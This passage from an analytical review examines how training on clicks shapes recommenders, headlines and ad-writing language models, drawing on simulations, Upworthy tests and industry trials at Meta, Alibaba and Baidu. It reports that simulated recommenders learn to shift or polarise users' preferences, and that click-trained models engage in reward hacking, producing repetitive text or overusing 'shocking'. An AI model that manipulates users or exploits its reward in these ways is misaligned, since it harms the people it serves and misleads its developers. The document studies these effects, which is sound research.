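Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. The learner was scored on how accurately it predicted which article a user would click on, so it gained from users being predictable, not from clicks. Whenever a topic took the top slot, the type of user who saw it became more interested in it. Users also returned more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, predictions improved sooner than with ordinary training, and users' interests drifted faster and further. This happened only among learners that were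 more than 60% accurate; below that level, there was less drift than with ordinary training.

Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Some of a site's improvement in predicting its audience can therefore come from other users leaving, rather than from anyone changing their mind. The researchers stress that they built some drift into the simulation, so the experiment tested only whether the training method increased it. They also tried rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own past influence. This largely solved the problem in the game but did not work on the news site.

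### Simulated users that a recommender can steer

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) directly compares short and long planning horizons for recommenders. Each simulated user's preferences are a point on a circle, and all users start in roughly the same place. Users choose more consistently in two other regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from users who move there. Engagement here means how well the chosen items fit a user's preferences, which is closer to enjoyment than to a click count. Users gradually adopt more "convenient" preferences, trading off what they value now against what they expect the feed to offer them.

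The researchers scored each recommender's items by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They treated the sum of the three scores as a better proxy for value to the user than any one score. They also trained versions of the recommenders to maximise this sum, which penalises a system for moving users away from their initial preferences and from those they would have developed with a random feed.

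| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Optimising over a longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the recommended items scored slightly below zero on users' original preferences. The next-step recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalised long-horizon system scored best on the sum, which it was trained to maximise. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% compared with the unpenalised version, and a platform might well disagree.

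The two reference points may also be poor measures of welfare. If a recommendation led someone to discover opera and love it, a measure based on her original preferences would count her new taste against the system. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that rewarding a system according to a fixed model of a user's tastes creates a related problem. If the user became interested in politics on her own, the system would still show her very little of it.

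A platform can't see its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried estimating them from logs of simulated users' choices. A penalised recommender trained on the estimated users had a true score of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The unpenalised system's estimated score was 7.17, more than twice its true score, but the estimates still ranked the two systems correctly. Testing a recommender this way before launch could therefore give a useful warning even if the estimated scores were far from the true ones.

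In Kasirzadeh and Evans's political example, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. The most left-wing user in training starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing partisan users an article from the other side makes them more likely, on average, to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

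The recommender learned to spend about the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side in the second quarter and mostly articles from the user's own side in the second half. This order can increase total clicks. Suppose that seven right-wing articles raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 60%. Showing each right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks compared with a left-wing one, or 2.1 in total. The 15 left-wing articles that follow gain 0.2 each, or 3 in total. If only ten articles were left, the gain would be 2 clicks, less than the 2.1 lost.

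In the simulation, the recommender gave centrist users centrist articles, and they did not become polarised. A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the best-performing source, achieved similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy when a milder one did about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that steering users gained the system little. But about a third of the cruder recommender's random choices came from the opposing side, so it also polarised partisan users slightly.

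The paper uses "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but its simulation changes how likely someone is to click. A user who clicks on more left-wing articles hasn't necessarily become more left-wing.

The simulations also make conflicting assumptions about how people's tastes change. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, showing a left-wing reader right-wing articles makes her like them more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, it makes her click more on left-wing articles. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, she moves towards tastes that she expects the feed to satisfy. A strategy that works under one of these assumptions could backfire under another. The simulations do show that a learner can exploit a pattern in how tastes change, if the pattern exists and is stable enough to learn.

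### How real tastes respond to exposure

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews psychological evidence that exposure can either raise or lower liking. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each further exposure raised their rating of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In other experiments, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in, and viewers' enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds each.

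The first premise is true in a weak sense, but repeating a theme to build a taste for it could just as easily make users tire of it. The exposures were also very short compared with months of using a feed. *SimUSER* (2025) simulated a longer exposure, using 50 language-model agents in place of people. After more than 20 pages of only action and horror films, the agents tended to rate those genres higher, but they may only be reproducing what psychologists have written about the effect.

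Users can also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions, these users prefer to adjust over time how much they ignore, even though they consume less content as a result. A system built on a model of passive users would overestimate how far it could shift their opinions.

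The second premise, that some tastes bring more engagement than others, is easier to accept. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for it: there is more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes engage more than people with lukewarm ones. Russell goes further and claims that political extremists are especially predictable, but none of the simulations tests this on real people.

### Whether deployed systems could find the strategy

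Some deployed systems are now rewarded for what users do later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses in several parts of its service. The rewards reflect how deeply people engage later in a session and whether they take up uses of the site beyond their established interests. In live experiments, they improved engagement and retention. Pinterest's rankers predict these rewards alongside immediate engagement, which falls short of planning a sequence of posts to change someone. One of the rewards directly encourages a change in what users do, but towards broader interests, which would probably make people harder to predict.

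*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that current ones do. It argues that any gain from making people more predictable would be too small to distinguish from noise, and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

Noise is probably the smaller obstacle on a large platform. Suppose seeing a certain post raises a user's CTR from 5% to 5.1% over the next 1,000 impressions. That is one extra click on top of about 50, which is impossible to notice in one person. But if the platform showed the post to one random group of users and withheld it from another, about 750 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect four times in five. That figure assumes everyone has the same underlying click rate. Real users vary a lot, so the platform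 would need many more people, but it may have millions.

The gain depends on how long the effect lasts. If it lasts for 1,000 impressions, the post adds one later click, which is as much as any post can get when it is shown. If it fades after 20 impressions, the post adds only 0.02 later clicks, and even a system with a long horizon would do better to show a post with a CTR three points higher. The experiments on songs and paintings make fading seem quite likely, though they measured enjoyment rather than later clicks.

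### Evidence from live feeds

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They chose a simulation in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences, and they warned that not all real settings are like this.

Most of the field evidence concerns political extremism. According to Curmei and colleagues, audits published up to 2022 found that recommended content was more diverse than what people consumed on their own, and that real systems did not show the strong polarisation predicted by theoretical models. *Book Review* (2020), a Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, similarly objects to claims of algorithmic radicalisation, citing a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism and research suggesting that YouTube's recommendations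 may even moderate viewers. The reviewer adds that YouTube's earlier algorithms may have been worse. According to research summarised in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), news recommendation algorithms can increase polarisation or reinforce filter bubbles, depending on their design and on users' predispositions.

These findings count against Russell's more dramatic examples, but they don't rule out the mechanism. A feed could steer people towards celebrity gossip or cookery, and an audit for extremism would miss it. An audit of what a feed shows also doesn't measure what its users have come to want.

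Drift is easier to explain. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which studies a temporary campaign in a field experiment, describes how such a campaign can change a feed even after it ends. A recommender has little data on how someone responds to a category of content it rarely shows them. During the campaign, it collects more of their responses to that category, and if its next update includes them, its recommendations stay different afterwards. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the system having a long horizon. Users' tastes may not have changed either, since the recommender could have detected an interest they already had.

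To separate steering from drift, a platform could randomly assign some users to a ranker that maximises the next click and others to one that maximises clicks over a long horizon. After several months, it could give both groups the same neutral feed and compare what they chose. If the long-horizon group had moved further towards tastes that yield more clicks, that would be evidence of steering. The platform could then shorten the horizon, but it would also need to stop selecting rankers for their long-run results. If both groups had moved equally far from their original tastes, shortening the horizon would not help.

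## Randomised headline tests and what wins clicks

The cleanest evidence of what a click signal rewards comes from publishers' headline tests, which randomly show visitors different headlines for the same article to find out which gets the most clicks. Because the assignment is random, the groups of readers are alike on average, so any difference in CTR too large to be luck must come from the presentation.

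Probably the largest public collection of randomised headline tests comes from Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 whose headlines many people called clickbait. *The Upworthy Research Archive* describes 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015, with about 150,000 versions and 538 million showings. Each version was a "package" of a headline and a picture, and editors published the winner widely. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) reports that the tests ran in a sidebar on Upworthy's article pages. The clicks therefore reflect what people already on the site chose to read next.

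*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons. The winning headline, which had a click-through rate of 1.10%, mentioned neither the girl nor the cartoons. Its writer claimed to have known which one "she" would pick, but added "It Still Crushed Me". The worst headline, which promised something troubling about the world we live in, had a rate of 0.66%.

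Much of that difference, though it looks large, could be luck. The headlines that Robertson and colleagues analysed had only about 3,800 impressions each on average, so the best headline would have had 42 clicks and the worst 25. Luck alone would typically put about 12 clicks between the best and worst of four equally good headlines. A single test is therefore a poor guide to what readers respond to, and researchers have to pool thousands of tests.

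### Negative words and group identity

Robertson and colleagues had data from 22,743 trials, with about 105,000 versions, 5.7 million clicks and 370 million impressions. They registered their hypotheses before they received these data. They removed the trials that varied only the picture, which left 12,448, and used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

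Those are percentages of the click rate, not percentage points. The average CTR was 1.39%, so a negative word raises it to about 1.42%, or one extra click in roughly 3,100 impressions. A positive word lowers it to about 1.38%, or one fewer click in roughly 7,200. Negative words raised clicks even though Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news, which might lead one to expect its readers to prefer cheerful headlines.

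The researchers had predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks. Sadness words raised the CTR slightly, but fear words and moral language lowered it. The result for anger was inconclusive, although an exploratory analysis linked outrage, which the researchers treated as a blend of two emotions, to more clicks. Earlier research had linked anger and fear to sharing, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that people may share for different reasons than they click, since other people can see what they share. If so, a feed trained on shares would amplify different emotions from one trained on clicks.

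Negativity seems to win more clicks when it is about another group. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, a preprint, analyses 43,932 headlines from the archive, with 164 million impressions:

| Language in the headline | Change in click rate |
|---|---|
| Negative only | +4.3% |
| Group identity only | +5.9% |
| Negative and group identity | +9.9% |
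| Negative about an out-group | +14.1% |
| Negative about an in-group | +1.6% |

The first two effects add up to 10.2%, which is about the same as the effect of combining them. The 14.1% increase for attacks on an out-group would raise the CTR from a base of 1.39% to about 1.59%, or one extra click in about 500 impressions. The preprint concludes that publishers have an incentive to disparage out-groups, which may increase hostility between groups. The click data support the claim about incentives but don't measure hostility.

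Longer headlines also got more clicks in a comparison of 24,333 pairs of headlines summarised by Matias (2024), one of the archive's maintainers. So did headlines with "I", "she" or "they", while those with "we" got fewer. *Reading dies in complexity* found that simpler headlines did better, but the correlation between simplicity and click rate was only 0.022, so simplicity accounted for about one two-thousandth of the variation. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested a wide range of features recommended by earlier research or by the industry. The features affected clicks, but not always in the recommended direction. A system trained on the results could learn the direction of each effect from the clicks, without needing the advice.

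### Curiosity gaps

A curiosity-gap headline leaves out information that the reader can get only by clicking. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias give an early example from Upworthy, whose founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is ...". The renamed video drew 17 million views. Such headlines are often called clickbait, but they don't necessarily promise more than the article delivers, and the article can be very good.

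Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether curiosity gaps work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine results: three in which the gap put readers off, two in which it attracted them and four with no clear effect. They suspected that researchers had gone wrong by sorting headlines into only two kinds. Psychological research suggests that people are most curious when they know something about a subject but not too much, so leaving out more information should help only up to a point.

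To test this, they scored headlines for concreteness, using existing ratings of individual words. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62, and names of people and places automatically score 5. A headline's score is the average of its words' scores, excluding most common function words. These scores correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of whole headlines. Across 8,977 tests, the researchers then compared headlines that had appeared with the same picture.

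When a test's headlines were all very vague, the model predicted a higher CTR for a more concrete headline (0.91%) than for a less concrete one (0.86%). When they were all very concrete, it predicted a lower CTR for the more concrete headline (1.06%) than for the less concrete one (1.17%). Neither complete vagueness nor a complete summary therefore maximises clicks. But Upworthy's incentive was mostly to be vaguer, because making a headline more concrete would have lowered clicks in 51% of tests and raised them in only 9%.

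Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that Upworthy's audience may have been unusually fond of vague headlines. By contrast, *The curiosity effect* found that readers on nine local newspaper sites chose summary headlines more often than curiosity headlines.

### Faulty tests and other sites

Some of Upworthy's tests were probably not properly randomised. A researcher noticed that certain tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions, and Matias and his colleagues traced the problem to a period of about six months. Their best guess is that the site chose headlines at random, but a cache, which stores copies of pages to handle heavy traffic, showed everyone the same headline until the stored copy expired. One headline might then have run mainly at lunchtime and another in the evening, so a difference in clicks could have come from the time of day.

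The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. In a correction, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) advise researchers studying cause and effect to leave out all tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. Seven teams that had already published such studies repeated their analyses without the suspect tests. Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results, and Matias reports no material change to any team's findings. The fault is therefore a weak reason to doubt the effect of negative words.

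A more serious difficulty is that Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not words. *Causal text* points out that headlines in such tests often differ by more than one word, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them. If Upworthy's writers tended to put negative words in headlines that also told a better story, some of the 2.3% would be due to the story. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but no adjustment covers everything that makes a headline attractive. Counting words is also crude, since the second most common "positive" word in their data was "pretty", which often means "fairly".

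*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint covering more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms, found that negative language had no effect on engagement on average. The effect varied widely between platforms, so negative headlines may get more clicks on some sites and fewer on others.

Researchers looked for the reason in five further experiments with 8,369 participants. In several of them, people rated how likely they were to read articles with headlines such as "Library Struggles to Attract Attention with New Kids' Reading Program" or a neutral alternative. When people wanted credible news, negative wording made them suspect manipulation and put them off. When they wanted entertainment, it could make an article more appealing. The preprint's longer summary attributes the differences between platforms to the audiences they attract. That is plausible, but the experiments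 measured what people said they would read, which is only indirect evidence about clicks on the 398 platforms.

If the explanation is right, clicks offer some protection against manipulation, at least on sites whose readers want credible news, but only when readers can recognise it in the headline. A model trained on one site's clicks could also learn a style that fails on another.

In *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021) studied 140,918 headline tests on 293 sites that used bandit-style software from Chartbeat, an analytics company. The median winner had a CTR 23% above its test's average. In a test of two headlines, that means about 60% more clicks per impression than the loser. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the researchers kept only tests with a statistically confident winner, which favours headlines that did well partly by chance.

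Yet their model, which used hundreds of text features, predicted winners only modestly better than simple baselines. Hagar and colleagues conclude that any particular writing style has only a marginal effect, and that much depends on the readers and the context. Choosing the right headline for a given story can evidently gain far more clicks than following a general rule such as "be negative".

### How a small edge accumulates

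An edge of 2.3% is far too small for an editor to notice. At a CTR of 1.39%, a publisher would need about 2.1 million impressions per headline for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 3,800 impressions each, a headline with one extra negative word would beat an otherwise equally attractive one in about 55% of tests. But a model trained on thousands of tests can detect the pattern, and editors who never notice it may still spread it by copying winning headlines.

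How fast it spreads depends on how they select. Imagine that 10% of a publisher's headlines start out negative, that the edge stays at 2.3%, and that each new batch has the same mix of styles as the headlines selected from the last one:

| Method of selection | Rounds until half the headlines are negative |
|---|---|
| Copy headlines in proportion to their click rates | About 97 |
| Copy the winner of each two-headline test, with 3,800 impressions per headline | About 24 |
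| Copy the winner of each two-headline test, with 2.1 million impressions per headline | About 3 |

Copying only the winning headlines makes a site drift faster because it ignores how much each one won by. More traffic speeds up the drift further, even with the same readers, because the slightly better headline wins more reliably.

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar shift in a single training run. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.19. With β at 0.1, the formula from the first section multiplies the odds of a negative headline by about 6.6, which raises the share of negative headlines from 10% to 42%.

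These figures hold only if the headlines are otherwise equally attractive, which they rarely are. If other differences changed the relative click rates of two headlines by about 30% (one standard deviation), the negative one would win only about 53% of the time. Its small edge would still accumulate, but the 24 rounds would become a little over 40, and the share after reinforcement learning would be about 24% instead of 42%.

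A headline style may also lose its advantage as it becomes common. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks, with the odds of a click falling by about 27% for each standard deviation later in the site's life. They suggest that clickbait worked best while it was new. That is reasonable, but publication dates weren't randomised, and Upworthy's audience may have changed. A general fall in clicks also doesn't show that negative words lost their advantage over other words.

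Headlines at other outlets also became more like Upworthy's. In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) followed about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. The study used Upworthy's headlines as its example of clickbait, and the outlets' headlines became more like clickbait on most of the features studied, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Repeated selection for clicks would produce this trend, but so would imitation of a famous site.

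### After the click

The Upworthy Research Archive contains only the total views and clicks for each package, so nobody can use it to find out whether the people who clicked on a headline felt cheated or came back the next day. Robertson and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how readers felt.

Smaller experiments have measured some of what the archive leaves out. In an experiment described in the Engaging News Project's *Clickbait headlines*, headlines phrased as questions gave people a worse opinion of the headline and lower expectations of the story than traditional headlines did. Headlines that hinted at something in the article without naming it, another common clickbait technique, had no detectable effect. People gave these reactions before reading the article, so the results don't show whether the article itself disappointed them.

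*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* comes closer to measuring whether a click benefits the reader. In two experiments, with 629 and 1,674 participants, people saw an accurate headline, a clickbait question or an exaggerated headline, either alone or with the full article. Those who read the article under an accurate headline were best at recognising information from it afterwards. This suggests that a misleading headline can make an article less useful even to someone who reads it all. But the researchers decided who read the article, and on a real site an exaggerated headline might attract readers who would otherwise have learned nothing from it.

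People may also click on things they consider less interesting. *Urges now, interests later* distinguished curiosity that feels like an urge from curiosity that comes from real interest, and found that people tend to satisfy the urge now and put off what interests them. This resembles the earlier model of an impulsive and a reflective self. A headline test records only what people choose now, so it would favour headlines that provoke the urge, even if the same readers would choose differently for tomorrow.

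These results don't establish how much value a click loses when a headline becomes more negative or more vague, but the *c* × *v* comparison shows how small a loss would leave readers worse off as a group. If a negative word raises clicks by 2.3%, readers are worse off once the average value of a click falls by more than about 2.2%. For the 14.1% gain from attacking an out-group, the threshold is about 12%.

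A publisher could look for a relative drop of 2.2% by asking people who clicked whether the article had been worth their time. If 70% normally said yes, the drop would bring that to about 68.4%, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 13,500 answers for each style of headline. The trials that Robertson and colleagues analysed recorded nearly 2.8 million clicks, so a survey answered by 1% of clickers would have been about large enough.

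## Language models trained on real clicks

A headline test can only choose among existing texts, but engineers can also train a language model on the results of past tests to write new texts like the winners. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Hughes, Chang and Zhang, who in 2019 trained a network to imitate human-written search advertisements and then used click data to reward it. Companies now do the same with large language models, and several have tested the results on live users.

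### How Meta trained AdLlama

Jiang and colleagues built AdLlama for a Meta tool that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser enters a text, such as an invitation to spend the weekend with a new book from her shop, and the tool suggests variations that she can use, edit or ignore. She can run up to five texts for one advertisement, and Facebook favours the ones that perform best.

Meta released the tool in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate rewritten advertisements. A larger language model had written these using instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". The synthetic rewrites were more creative than human ones but contained more invented details, so Meta trained a second model that also learned from rewrites by human contractors. AdLlama starts from this second model, a version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, and adds a training stage called reinforcement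 learning with performance feedback.

The feedback came from an older tool that let advertisers try several of their own texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions. They formed about 7 million pairs of texts from the same advertisement and marked the text with the higher CTR in each pair as preferred. They attribute the difference in CTR within each pair directly to the text. That may be too confident, because the tool shifted impressions towards the better performers while the advertisement ran, so two texts could have run at different times or reached different people.

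They then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the pairs. On pairs held out of training, it picked the text with the higher CTR about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But even a perfect reward model would make many mistakes on this test, because the labels are noisy. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3% and get 2,000 impressions each, the better one gets more clicks only about 70% of the time. The researchers also tried predicting each text's CTR directly, but that model ranked similar texts less accurately.

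In the last stage, they trained the language model to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL − α × length(*y*)

Here *x* is the advertisement to rewrite, *y* is the model's rewrite and *r* is the reward model's score. The middle term is the drift penalty from the first section, measured from the imitation model. The researchers added the last term, which subtracts α for every token (a word or part of a word), because the model tended to write texts that were too long. If α were 0.01, a rewrite 50 tokens longer than another would need a reward 0.5 higher to match its total, which means winning about 62% of comparisons between the two.

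The researchers trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats the cycle of writing and scoring described in the first section but limits how much the model can change in one step. The reward rose reliably, but after a certain point the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. The likely cause was reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model instead of writing better advertisements. The researchers therefore saved versions of the model during training and chose among them using a small set of human judgements of quality and a second reward model trained on different data. The human judgements thus influenced which version Meta used but were not part of the reward.

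AdLlama learned in a single offline round from clicks on advertisements that people had written, not on advertisements it had written itself. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding clicks on AdLlama's advertisements in later rounds, which would create the second feedback loop described in the first section.

### The Facebook trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta ran a trial with 34,849 US advertisers, randomly giving 17,217 of them AdLlama and the rest the imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR (p = 0.0296). Their CTR was roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, which is about one extra click per 500 impressions.

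The 6.7% estimate is fairly imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%. Without statistical adjustment, the click-through rates were 3.44% for AdLlama and 3.04% for the other group, a relative difference of 13%. The 6.7% figure is safer because it adjusts for each advertiser's past CTR and other characteristics. The trial is good evidence that training on clicks raises clicks, because AdLlama started from the same imitation model that the other group used.

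It is less clear how much better AdLlama's texts were. The CTR covers all the new advertisements that each advertiser created to prompt an action such as a purchase or a sign-up, even those where she ignored the tool's suggestions. This dilutes the effect, so the gain on texts that AdLlama wrote could be larger than 6.7%. But advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 per advertiser instead of 16.8, for about the same number of advertisements. Facebook therefore had more texts to choose from for each advertisement, which may explain some of the gain.

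Jiang and colleagues take the additional variations as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions, which is plausible. Advertisers also filtered the suggestions, since no text ran unless they chose it. They have good reason to reject false claims about their own products, which can lead to refunds and lawsuits. The researchers did not include this filter in the reward model, although they suggest weighting CTR by how likely advertisers are to select a text. A system that published its texts without advertisers' approval might get more clicks than AdLlama and mislead more people.

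Neither the paper nor its supplement reports any measure of accuracy, purchases or user satisfaction, and neither compares the style of the two models' texts. The extra clicks could have come from clearer product descriptions, false urgency or both.

The researchers, all current or former Meta employees, call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. Whether returns improved depends on what the extra clickers did next. If one clicker in a hundred normally buys something but none of the extra ones do, purchases per click fall from 1% to about 0.94%, and an advertiser who pays by the click pays 6.7% more for the same number of sales.

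Jiang and colleagues use CTR as a proxy because purchases are sparse. That is a good reason not to train on purchases, since training compares individual texts and each text would need enough purchases. It is a weaker reason not to report them, because a trial can add up purchases across thousands of advertisers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in purchase rate from 1% to 0.94%, Meta would need about 380,000 clicks in each group, or roughly 12 million impressions. That is about 700 impressions per advertiser, and the advertisers in the trial had averaged about 16 million each over their lifetimes. A real comparison would need more data because purchase rates vary between advertisers, but it would probably still be feasible if enough of them shared their sales records.

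### What other companies put in the reward

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for product titles on an online shopping platform. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an off-the-shelf model's titles got 9.8% fewer clicks than titles written by people. Their first attempt at training on clicks also failed, as a model trained on 50,000 pairs beat the human-written title for only 42% of items.

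They blamed a lack of data, because most products had few views during the two weeks of testing. Models trained on products with at most 100 views identified the better title in 52.3% of well-tested pairs, while those trained on products with more than 500 views did so in 57.6%, which is close to the accuracy of Meta's reward model.

The researchers then had the model imitate a different proven title each time, to get more varied candidates. They also gave some training pairs more weight than others. They ran every test on two separate groups of users and gave a pair full weight if the same title won in both groups, and half weight if not. The weight also rose with the winner's lead in CTR, which AdLlama's training pairs did not record. But the researchers measured each lead relative to the largest lead for the same product, so a product's only winning title got the maximum weight for its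 lead, even if the lead was small.

In a two-week test, the new model's titles beat the human-written title for 60.2% of products and got 4.76% more clicks overall. Without the weights, the gain in clicks was 3.48%. When the platform used the system for all its traffic, the gain was 1.11%, so the short test may have overstated the benefit. Advertising revenue per thousand impressions rose by 1.02%, but this is weak evidence that shoppers liked what they found, because revenue rises with clicks if advertisers pay by the click.

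The training objective had no term for accuracy, but shoppers may have benefited anyway. Chen and colleagues describe many of the human-written titles as informative but stuffed with keywords and hard to read, and the new titles as concise. Optimising for clicks can make text clearer, especially when the original was written for a search engine.

RELATE, a system that Wang, Luo and colleagues built for search advertisements at Baidu, rewards the predicted share of impressions that end in both a click and a conversion, rather than clicks alone. A conversion is a purchase or another result the advertiser wants. RELATE also rewards quality, which includes suitable length and format, relevance, factual correctness and the absence of exaggerated or misleading claims. A separate diversity term penalises phrases that the model uses too often.

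To see what each term contributed, the researchers added them one at a time and scored the resulting models after 150 training steps:

| What the reward covered | Length and format | Predicted conversions per impression | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.937 | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.834 | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.824 | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
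| Semantic quality added | 0.812 | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same terms, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.815 | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Semantic quality covers correctness, relevance and whether the text makes misleading or otherwise risky claims. Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but semantic quality fell from 0.881 to 0.658 and diversity fell by more than half. Neither model had trained on those two measures, so the comparison is a fair test of what happens to qualities the reward leaves out. The high scores in the last two rows are less impressive, because those models trained on the same kinds of score the table reports.

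The full system kept less than a quarter of the predicted gain in conversions. Perhaps false or exaggerated claims would have brought in more customers, and the quality terms prevented that. Or perhaps the model trained mainly on conversions had learned to write texts that the predictor wrongly scored highly, as AdLlama did late in its training. These scores don't show which explanation is correct, and the live results cover only the full system and two older models.

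In live use, RELATE raised conversions per impression by 9.19% over Baidu's older model. Its texts passed the company's compliance screening 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the older model. In 300 comparisons with a newer model that imitated successful advertisements, human judges preferred RELATE's text 49% of the time and the other model's 9%.

The researchers also published examples of searches for information. The earlier models tended to reply with general information, while RELATE organised its text more around what the advertiser was selling. Wang, Luo and colleagues consider this a better balance between answering the question and winning a customer, but it may have been worse for a searcher who only wanted an answer.

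The three companies used different comparisons and measures, so the sizes of their gains don't show which reward works best:

| Study | What training rewarded | Compared with | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Clicks, with penalties for drift and length | An imitation model | CTR up 6.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Clicks, weighted by the size and reliability of the lead | Human-written titles | CTR up 1.11% |
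| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Conversions, quality and diversity | An older production model | Conversions per impression up 9.19% |

### Drift towards clickbait

Researchers have also trained models on the Upworthy headline tests and measured how the models' language changed. Sudhir, a marketing professor at Yale, reports in his February 2026 slides *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* that standard training on these tests made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. He used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on pairs of headlines, without a separate reward model. The model overused a few words and almost stopped using less common ones.

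*From What Works to Why It Works*, an abstract for what appears to be a newer version of the same research, reports, for example, that the word "shocking" appeared in 0.7% of generated headlines before this training and 43.7% afterwards. The odds of the word appearing rose by a factor of about 110. The reweighting formula would produce that increase from a win rate of just under 62% if β were 0.1.

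That would be an unusually large advantage for one word. By the last section's estimate, a headline with one extra negative word would win only about 55% of tests with typical Upworthy traffic. Either "shocking" was far more effective than most negative words, or the training exaggerated a small advantage. The abstract calls the result reward hacking, which suggests the second explanation. But if "shocking" did win that many clicks, the model was doing what its training rewarded, and more accurate training would not remove the word.

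Part of the problem may be that individual tests are noisy. Sudhir's slides include a test in which one headline got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions and another got 26 from 2,974. He attributes the 38% difference in CTR to framing, but two equally good headlines would show a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time. A model trained on such pairs learns partly from chance differences, and a word that appeared in several headlines that won by chance could look more effective than it is.

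*Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) proposes training the model on reasons as well as results. According to the newer abstract, a language model looks at small batches of headline pairs and generates hypotheses about why the winners won. The researchers test whether each hypothesis improves the generated headlines across the training data, then search for the best combination and use it in training the headline-writing model. The hypotheses limit the direction in which that model can move from the original, in addition to the limit that the penalty β puts on the distance.

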